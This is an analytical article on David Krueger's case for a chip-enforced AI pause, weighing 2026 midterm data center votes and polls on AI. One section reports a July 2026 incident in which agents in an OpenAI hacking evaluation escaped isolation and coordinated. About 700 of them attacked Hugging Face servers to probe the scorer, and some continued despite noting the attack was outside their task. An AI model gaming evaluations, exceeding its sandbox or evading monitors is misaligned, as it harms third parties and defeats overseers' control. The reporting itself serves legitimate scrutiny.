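# Do US voters want a pause on AI itself? David Krueger's argument after the 2026 midterms and his plan to enforce a pause through chips

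## What did David Krueger argue after the 2026 midterms?

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, an opinion article published in the business magazine Fortune on 19 November 2026, David Krueger argued that Americans want AI development itself to stop, that Congress should act on that wish, and that governments can enforce a pause by controlling which chips get made. An AI pause would halt the development of more capable AI, but people could keep using existing models. For years the demand for a pause came mainly from academics and campaigners. Krueger's article linked two developments from 2026: senior staff at the leading AI companies began to ask for ways to slow down that summer, and voters in many parts of the United States turned against the data centers that house AI in November's midterm elections.

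Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who studies machine learning safety. He initiated the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also founded Evitable, a non-profit in Berkeley, California that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Evitable says its core message is that AI is "a political choice".

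So he writes as an advocate, and he had a stake in this election. His funding proposal on the donation site Manifund, *Evitable*, listed as a goal making the midterms a "referendum" on frontier AI development, which means building models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The proposal had a closing date of 1 February 2026, nine months before the vote. Krueger's claim in November that the election was about AI may well be right, but it is not an independent observation, and it needs support from ballots and polls that Evitable had no hand in.

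### Chips, training and three different demands

Krueger's plan depends on the difference between training an AI model and running it, which is called inference. A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a computer finds those numbers by running the model on data or practice tasks, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating. Inference uses the finished model to get answers and doesn't change the weights. Both are done on AI chips, such as the data center GPUs (graphics processing units) that Nvidia sells, and most of these chips can do either. Data centers house thousands of them and supply the power and cooling they need.

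Training depends especially on the links between chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the calculations within a training step run in parallel, but each step can start only after all the GPUs have exchanged their results from the previous one. Training a model with a trillion weights therefore requires tens of thousands of GPUs working as one machine.

A data center moratorium, an AI slowdown and an AI pause are different political demands that are easy to confuse. A moratorium stops new data centers from being built in a given place. It leaves AI development legal, so a company that loses a site in one county can look for another or train on chips it already owns. A slowdown lets development continue at a reduced pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks developers to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026),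 and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member whom Axios quoted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), describes pacing as taking enough time to meet reasonable safety bars rather than a fixed delay.

An AI pause goes further than either, stopping all work on more capable models. Krueger wants an immediate, indefinite and international pause with the force of law. A resident who votes against a server farm because of her power bill may also favor such a pause, but her vote isn't evidence that she does.

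### The argument in six steps

Laid out in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Voters rejected data centers. Krueger counts 40 of 41 ballot measures that went against the industry, and he points to candidates who won after calling for a moratorium on construction.
2. They want AI development paused as well. He cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favor a pause, and in which most would have American companies stop on their own until Congress acts.
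3. The matter is urgent. He describes a growing cybersecurity crisis, which experts warn could foreshadow a similar one in biosecurity.
4. A data center moratorium is not enough. AI development drives the building boom, and a ban on new buildings does not end it.
5. Chips are the point of control. AI development is no force of nature, he writes, but an investment of trillions of dollars in some of the most sophisticated devices in existence, and governments can act on devices.
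6. A pause through chips requires neither trust in China nor damage to the US economy. Factories would stop making chips for training and make "inference-only" chips, which run approved models and nothing else. Krueger and his co-authors call this a "hardwired" pause. A thief or smuggler who got hold of such a chip could not use it to push AI capabilities forward.

Later evidence can confirm or correct Krueger's claims about what voters did and what they told pollsters. His conclusion also depends on a judgement that no survey can establish, that Congress has a duty to enact what a majority favors on this subject. His claim that a data center moratorium falls short depends partly on whether, and how fast, AI development would continue without new buildings, and partly on his goal of pausing AI itself. For a voter who wants a lower power bill, the moratorium may be enough.

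### The break-in at Hugging Face

Krueger cites several incidents as grounds for urgency. The one that did the most to bring a pause into national politics arose during a July 2026 OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gave each AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) a program to break into and a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to retrieve as proof. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have and intended the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

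Many of the agents had tasks with no known solution. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up when the agents started to confer. The agents conferred through a message board they had made. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and that it carried more than 70,000 messages and files.

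About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. No human had told them to do this. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway, while others declined to take part.

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI described the models as seeking the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly sought to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a shortcut to the flags, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

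OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own servers and disclosed it on 16 July. By then, the agents had returned to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

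OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. In August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered one stage of training at one company, which set its own timetable.

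The political effect was wider. Pressure had been building since spring. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don’t want a pause"; they want to be able to have one later.

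The break-in is good evidence that a leading developer can lose track of what its own systems are doing, for days, while they attack a third party. It is weaker evidence for Krueger's argument that a pause is needed. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but had not run them on this test. In a retrospective check, it found that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, the remedy is better safeguards, with development slowed when they fall behind. But OpenAI did the check itself, and its failure to use monitors it already had weakens the case for self-regulation. METR's findings are also limited, because its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and the breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside the scope of their investigation.

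### The chip claims and the judgement under them

Krueger's claims about chips are stronger for new chips than for those already sold. Only a handful of firms make the most advanced processors, the memory that goes with them and the machines that print them. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, concludes that governments could monitor this production or in the worst case halt it, and that nobody today could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, rates tracking chips already sold as considerably harder than tracking new production.

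Older chips could still train AI after a halt to production. Krueger argues that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of them, a figure from the analysis he published with a team of 26 researchers. His plan depends heavily on this figure. His promise about the economy is a forecast, with large sums at stake. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

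His plan has changed on this point. In *AI is not inevitable*, a 2025 post announcing Evitable, he proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. A hardwired pause would keep the factories open and let the public keep its chatbots, which makes it much easier to win support for. But compliance would be harder to check, because an inspector can see that a factory has closed but would need to know a good deal about its chips to confirm that they cannot train a model.

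Krueger's argument rests on the risk that humans will lose control of superhuman AI. In the 2025 post, he argues that this danger is big and that nobody should accept it while "any non-horrible thing" could avert it. He does not claim that loss of control is certain, but he treats the uncertainty as a reason to stop. He reasoned the same way about the July incident in comments on the forum GreaterWrong, where he asked whether the model's weights had left OpenAI's servers and put the burden of proof on the company.

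Amodei accepts that the risks are serious but draws a different conclusion because he also weighs the harm that waiting could do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, an indefinite pause also risks lives. Krueger had argued in January 2026, in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, that if humanity goes extinct, every other effort at resilience is meaningless. That principle is hard to dispute, but someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, and that the kind of pause Krueger proposes would reduce the risk only slightly, can accept it and still side with Amodei.

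## What did the midterms show about data centers and AI?

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers. In 40 of them they took the side that limits or opposes construction, as Krueger wrote. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the total for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks US elections. Grouped by the effect of a yes vote, the measures were:

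| A yes vote would have | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| banned data centers, fully or partly | 17 | all passed |
| stopped new ones for six months | 3 | all passed |
| set zoning rules, or required voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | all passed |
| expressed opposition, without legal force | 2 | both passed |
| expressed support, without legal force | 7 | all failed |
| moved a particular site or project forward | 6 | all failed |
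| required stricter reviews of large developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | failed |

Voters approved limits on data centers and rejected measures to support them, so a habit of voting the same way on every measure can't explain the outcome. But nine of the 41 measures are nonbinding, and none covered a whole state. An Ohio campaign for a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures it needed, according to Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker from the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies.

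The measures deal with land, power, water and money. Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio requires voter approval for any development, data center or not, that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power demand, or half a million gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters gave themselves a veto over projects above $450 million on one undeveloped site. Perry, Ohio now requires financial guarantees from developers of very large data centers who want certain tax incentives. Wilmington, Ohio refused to rezone four parcels where, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a developer had proposed a $6 billion data center.

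Most of the November votes were not close. In *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI*, a Fortune commentary, Minevich (2026) writes that the margin cleared 70 percent in most of them, presumably meaning the winning side's share. Earlier in the year, two cities held related votes. Monterey Park, California banned data centers in June by 86 percent to 14, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent backed a rule that requires voter approval for large tax incremental districts, areas where a city spends the growth in property tax on the development itself.

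None of Ballotpedia's summaries of the November measures mentions the development of AI models. The failed Ohio amendment would have applied to buildings used for "digital data processing", which describes a bank's servers as well as a cluster that trains AI. A limit in megawatts also applies equally to training and inference, which Krueger's plan depends on separating.

### The exception in Harwood

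Voters in Harwood, a town of about 819 people, rejected a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city approved a large development. The vote was 325 to 105, or 76 percent to 24, as Greenwood reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital already had under way in the town. The mayor, Blake Hankey, argued that the measure also covered other businesses and would have been a financial burden on a small city.

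The measure's supporters blame the campaign against it. A coalition of residents and the regional chamber of commerce paid for mailers that urged a no vote, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, said someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more burdensome. He said he would probably have voted no himself if he had read only that summary.

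Harwood is a poor example of a town that likes data centers, because its voters turned down a review procedure. The same caution applies to the other 40 results. Voters in Perry asked for financial guarantees, which doesn't show what they think of AI research.

### The candidates Krueger cites

Krueger's main example is Texas, where the Democrat Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott, a three-term Republican governor who had always won by double digits. Hinojosa campaigned on a temporary moratorium on data center construction. Curi reports in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (2026) that she wanted construction to wait until the state had passed laws on its effects on water, electricity, air and property rights, in a legislative session that ends in mid-2027. The delay could still matter a lot, since Texas accounts for 41 percent of the new US data center capacity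 expected in 2028. Abbott had shifted too, pausing new connections to the grid in August. By November, both candidates had proposed holding back some construction.

Krueger writes that Kelly Ayotte, New Hampshire's vulnerable Republican governor, adopted the call for a moratorium and won reelection. In the same election, both chambers of the state legislature went from Republican to Democratic control. Her stance on data centers may have helped her outperform other Republicans, but sitting governors often do better than their party.

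Krueger leaves out Pennsylvania, where the result helps his argument less. The Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, promised a statewide moratorium on new data centers, as Garekar reported in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (2026). Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who had once promoted data centers, offered binding standards on electricity costs, water use and transparency. Shapiro won, so promising a moratorium was not enough to elect Garrity. His victory doesn't prove that Pennsylvanians preferred standards to a moratorium, because he already had a comfortable lead in August and the year favored Democrats.

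Elsewhere the winners' demands varied. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the new Democratic governors of Ohio and Georgia promised moratoriums. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, said in an advertisement that he would make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

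A few House races dealt more directly with AI policy. Democratic groups attacked Republican incumbents over a 2025 vote that would have severely weakened state AI laws, and Democrats won several of those seats, in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Those races are better evidence that voters want AI regulated than any zoning vote. They are still weak evidence that voters want a pause, because a state can regulate AI without stopping its development, and Democrats gained seats across the country for many other reasons.

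### The industry's campaign money

Leading the Future, a political network that Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman support, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its affiliated groups helped candidates from both parties. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that super PACs in favor of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.)

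The side backed by technology money did better in California, where early returns had a proposed 5 percent wealth tax on people with more than $1 billion heading for defeat. The state's technology leaders mounted well-funded opposition to the ballot measure, but prominent Democrats, including Governor Gavin Newsom, also opposed it, so the money may not have decided the result.

### What voters objected to

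Most of the stated objections concern the buildings and their effects on neighbors. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists demand for water and electricity, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. Garekar quotes a resident who compared the noise to "a plane in the sky that never lands". Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports anger over utility costs and pollution and describes a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers.

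Many people also resented who was profiting from data centers and who was making the decisions about them. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, said rural Texans saw the same officials closing schools and giving billions to data centers. In Harwood, the city council had approved Applied Digital's project a month after it became public, and residents said they felt blindsided.

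AI itself came up mainly as a threat to jobs. Mills reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from young union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were just starting. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, participants described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When Buchanan explained that data centers also support GPS and Netflix, participants replied that those services already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more data centers.

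That reply fits Krueger's argument better than a complaint about noise does, because a quieter data center would not resolve it. But reporters heard little from voters about losing control of AI, the danger that drives Krueger's own case. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did mention human extinction in his victory speech, but he was attacking technology executives who warn of it while they "dig bunkers for themselves".

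### One percent, or more than half?

When Buchanan's firm Cygnal asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1 percent. Other surveys seem to contradict this. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority told exit pollsters data centers were a top issue. Minevich cites an NBC News exit poll in which more than half called AI and data centers a major factor.

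These results can all be true because they measure different things. Salience is how much an issue affects a voter's choice, which is separate from the voter's opinion on it. Cygnal's figure appears to count only each voter's main motive, whereas a voter can call several issues major factors. Out of 100 voters, one might put AI first while 55 others put prices or Donald Trump first and still call data centers a major factor.

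The categories also overlap. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up may blame a data center but tell a pollster that her main concern is the cost of living. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), a survey of 3,000 midterm voters for the polling project Navigator Research, found that inflation and the cost of living were the top motive, with healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also counting. *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that the same voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by double digits. Still, few of them chose a candidate because of AI.

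Cygnal's 1 percent therefore probably understates the role of data centers, and "major factor" probably overstates it, since respondents can easily agree that an issue matters. Newsweek reported Cygnal's finding without the question's wording or the sample size, so the exact number deserves little weight. The low ranking is easier to believe because it fits with Navigator's results.

A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without weighing it against others. A voter can choose her senator because of grocery prices and reject a data center on the same ballot. This is how 40 of 41 measures could go against the industry in an election that was mostly about other things.

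Salience matters to Krueger because he wants Congress to act, and a politician can safely ignore a majority whose votes don't depend on the issue. Abbott and Shapiro both became more skeptical of data centers before election day, evidently because they thought they couldn't ignore voters on the issue. Cygnal's respondents also named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on, though a crackdown could fall short of a pause.

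### Three ways to read the result

Krueger takes the votes as a sign that people want AI development to stop. His reading has some support from people who don't share his goal. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the Newsweek event that broader anxieties about AI shaped how people saw data centers, though he also thought their complaints about bills and water should be taken seriously. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that the vote gave Americans a tangible way to fight back. Wilmington residents, for example, could vote on four parcels of land, whereas few people can influence what OpenAI trains next.

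Minevich thinks voters want better terms for the buildout. He expects a slowdown and lists conditions that he believes even opponents would accept: data centers should pay for their own grid upgrades, sign longer contracts, publish their water and energy use, and cut consumption at peak hours. He cites a Duke University estimate that the existing grid could take on roughly 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent.

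Brown's advertisement and Hinojosa's temporary moratorium fit this reading well, but the ballot measures fit it less well. Of the 27 that passed, 17 were full or partial bans and only five set rules or conditions. A town that wanted a better deal might be expected to ask for one, as Perry did. But towns generally control land use and have little say over electricity rates, so a ban may be the only strong tool available to a resident who would have settled for a lower bill.

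The third reading is that voters were angry at technology companies and the economy in general, and data centers were a convenient target. Data for Progress' *blue? for november? groundbreaking!* (2026), a newsletter from a progressive polling firm, credits the Democrats' victory to economic populism whose villains included billionaires, Big Tech and data center developers. Mamo said voters "weren’t really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. Trump's unpopularity also helped Democrats. Most voters appeared exhausted by him, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

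General discontent explains the candidate races better than it explains the local measures. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that restricted data centers, which would be odd if the measures were mainly a protest against the president's party. General discontent also fits poorly with the result on California's wealth tax, which a revolt against billionaires should have helped.

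A voter can also have several of these motives at once. A nurse in Ohio may fear for her job, resent her power bill and dislike Silicon Valley, but she can only vote yes or no. All three readings predict that she will vote for the ban, but they differ on what would satisfy her afterwards. She might accept a data center that covered its own costs if Minevich is right, but if Krueger is right, moving it to Indiana would not help, since the company could still train its next model there.

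The places that voted were also far from a random sample, so the 40-to-1 result can't serve as an estimate of national opinion. Ohio and Illinois accounted for 28 of the 41 measures. In a September count by Ballotpedia, residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, and local governments had referred the other seven. A petition takes organizers and many signatures, so these votes tend to happen where opposition is already strong. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a data center collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and no vote took place.

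Selection alone doesn't account for the hostility, however. Roughly three quarters of voters in the NBC exit poll opposed a data center in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports big majorities against. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. These polls support Krueger's claim that Americans have turned against data centers. To show that they also want a pause on AI, he needs surveys about AI development itself, because no town can put that on its ballot.

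## Do Americans want a pause on AI, or something milder?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to regulate it more. Whether most also want development to stop depends on how pollsters ask. About three in ten choose stopping when they can choose slowing down instead, but many more support a pause when the poll offers no milder option.

### The polls behind Krueger's claim

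Krueger links to a Wall Street Journal poll from September 2026 and a Politico poll from 16 September to support his claim that Americans of all political stripes favor a pause. He links to a CNBC report of 24 October for his claim that most would have US companies pause on their own until Congress acts. The only percentage he gives is the 70 percent of Democrats who support such a unilateral pause. His article doesn't include sample sizes, a figure for Republicans or the wording of any question, so readers can't tell whether the people who backed a pause were offered a milder option.

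The 70 percent figure is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than it may seem, because most Americans could support a unilateral pause even if most Republicans and most independents did not. If Democrats make up a third of a sample, 70 percent of them is about 23 people in every 100. A majority then requires only about 27 of the other 67, or just over 40 percent.

The pause would also last only "until Congress acts," so it could end with a law that sets safety standards. Someone tired of waiting for regulation might back the pause to force it. Krueger wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium, which is a much bigger commitment. But the unilateral pause is harder to accept than his in one respect, because American companies would stop while Chinese ones carried on. Krueger writes that people support it despite Chinese competition, but he doesn't say whether the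 question mentioned China.

### Worry, speed and regulation

Many Americans share the worry behind Krueger's case. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 38 percent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and a quarter were not concerned. But when respondents were asked which worried them more, 52 percent named people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent named autonomous AI agents doing so, which is the danger Krueger's argument is mainly about.

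Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

The most detailed recent figures on how Americans view the speed of AI development come from the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent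 thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

A question about speed can't distinguish support for a pause from support for a slowdown, because people who want every AI lab shut and people who only want a few extra months of testing would both answer "too fast". Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to create assignments, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government lets AI companies "do whatever they want", and she asked for protection for children, teenagers and privacy. She was asking for rules, which Congress could pass without stopping anyone's research.

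The AP-NORC poll found nearly the same share of people saying AI is advancing too quickly as a poll seven months earlier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent in February. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Krueger and others treated the attack as a turning point. The two organizations worded their questions differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the attack changed many people's minds about the speed of AI. The attack may still have strengthened the views of people who already thought AI was advancing too quickly.

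At least one poll found a smaller share. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports for the news site Semafor that half of 1,502 registered voters polled in September said AI was moving too fast. AI also came last among the 13 issues those voters said they cared about, much as it did in the post-election survey Mills reported.

Majorities also favor more regulation:

- In February and March, 65 percent of 1,330 adult citizens told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.
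- In an earlier survey, from March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough, up from 69 percent a year before.
- In August, 59 percent wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

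In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 91 percent of respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. This support probably comes partly from distrust of the companies, since 74 percent said they had little or no trust in the people who lead them.

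### Slow down or stop?

The same survey included the question most relevant to Krueger's claim. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which of four options came closest to their view of what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. The remaining 23 percent picked one of the other two options or gave no answer.

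CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were also optimistic about scientific advances.

Many people therefore share Krueger's fear but don't support a halt. Krueger treats uncertainty about extinction as a sufficient reason to stop. In the Quinnipiac survey, at least 59 percent of the people concerned about human survival preferred some other course, even assuming that everyone who chose to stop was also concerned.

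A different question produces a very different result. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that called for a six-month pause on large AI training runs in 2023, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The shares total well over 100 percent, so at least a third of respondents supported both.

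Nobody can literally develop a technology slowly and pause it at the same time. Some respondents may have meant a pause first and careful development afterwards. Others were probably expressing general caution and would have agreed with almost any proposal that sounded careful.

Both the majority for a pause and the majority against stopping can come from the same public. Take 100 Americans whose opinions never change:

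- 30 want to stop AI development and like that option best.
- 34 would rather slow it down but would accept a pause.
- 13 want to slow it down and would reject a pause.
- 23 want neither or don't know.

If these people were asked whether they support a pause, as the Future of Life Institute asked, 64 would say yes. If they were given the Quinnipiac University Poll's choices, 30 would say stop and 47 would say slow down, and a journalist could report that 70 percent don't want to stop. The same people could give both sets of answers without contradicting themselves. The 34 people in the second group account for the difference between 64 and 30, and the real polls don't show how large that group is. The two surveys were also about a year apart, and proving that AI is safe is a higher bar than evaluating whether it is.

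Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. This doesn't imply that they want to stop AI development now, since a voter can oppose superintelligence and still want a better chatbot next year. But it does suggest that many people think some kinds of AI should not be built at all, which a poll question about the speed of development wouldn't measure.

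The main results, grouped by what the pollsters asked about, are:

| Subject | Source and date of survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| Concern | YouGov, September 2026 | risks "very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Speed | Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
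| Speed | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Speed | Gold, September 2026 | half too fast |
| Regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 65% say government has done too little |
| Regulation | Rutgers University, August 2026 | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Regulation | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% for independent safety standards, 9% against |
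| Slowdown | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 47% slow down, when stopping was also an option |
| Slowdown | CBS News, September 2026 | Americans want to slow development but not stop it |
| Pause | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | just under two-thirds for an immediate pause until safety is proven |
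| Ban | Mousicos, October 2026 | over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI |

### How the wording changes the answer

Offering people a middle option draws them away from both ends, and so does letting them say they have no opinion. In Pew Research Center's poll, 16 percent were not sure about the speed of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everybody gave an opinion. Larger shares than in Pew's poll said the pace was about right or too slow, but about the same share said it was too fast. That suggests the people who call AI too fast hold the view fairly firmly, while many who seem content haven't thought much about it.

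Opinion about AI policy is less firm. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, let people say they were unsure about Donald Trump's handling of the issue. Twenty-nine percent did, while 52 percent disapproved and 19 percent approved. Less than two weeks later, the AP-NORC poll of adults found 67 percent disapproval (Ortutay and Sanders) and 31 percent approval (Labow), which leaves hardly anyone undecided. The samples differ, but a gap that large probably means that many people give an opinion only when a pollster presses for one. The same is likely to happen in polls about a pause, which is a less familiar subject than the president.

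Most registered voters favored caution on AI in a December 2025 Fox News poll, even when the question mentioned competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China on AI. Republicans cared more about competing with China than Democrats did.

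These results are encouraging for Krueger, but neither measures support for a pause. A voter who favors a careful approach may well believe that American companies can take one and still stay ahead of China. Krueger's CNBC figure comes closest to measuring whether voters would accept an American halt if China continued, but its value depends on whether the pollster made that trade-off clear.

Pollsters also tend to mention only mild downsides. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77 percent said companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 percent favored rapid advances. In *Trump and AI*, 76 percent of likely voters prioritized safety and 12 percent innovation. Slower progress is a vague loss that few people would notice in their own lives. Support would probably fall if pollsters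 told respondents that a pause could shrink their retirement savings or delay a cancer drug, and rise if they described what the agents did to Hugging Face.

Some people agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit researchers call acquiescence. It inflates support when pollsters ask only whether someone favors a proposal. Pollsters can reduce it by making people choose between two or more positions, because there is then no single statement to agree with. Quinnipiac did this in its question about pace. The Future of Life Institute survey measured support for a pause on its own, so its result is more prone to this bias.

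Leading examples can add to it. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three percent of adults said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. It is a little surprising that more than a third did not say yes, since the question asked only whether AI *could* be used dangerously. The next question in the published results is whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. If people answered in that order, they had just been thinking about nuclear weapons. Fox News warns readers of its own polls that "question wording and order can influence results".

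### Who paid, and who wrote the headline

Several of these surveys come from groups that want stricter AI policy. A sponsor can get a helpful number without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and which answers to publicize. The Future of Life Institute had already campaigned for a pause when it asked people about one, so its two-thirds figure deserves less weight than Quinnipiac University's 30 percent.

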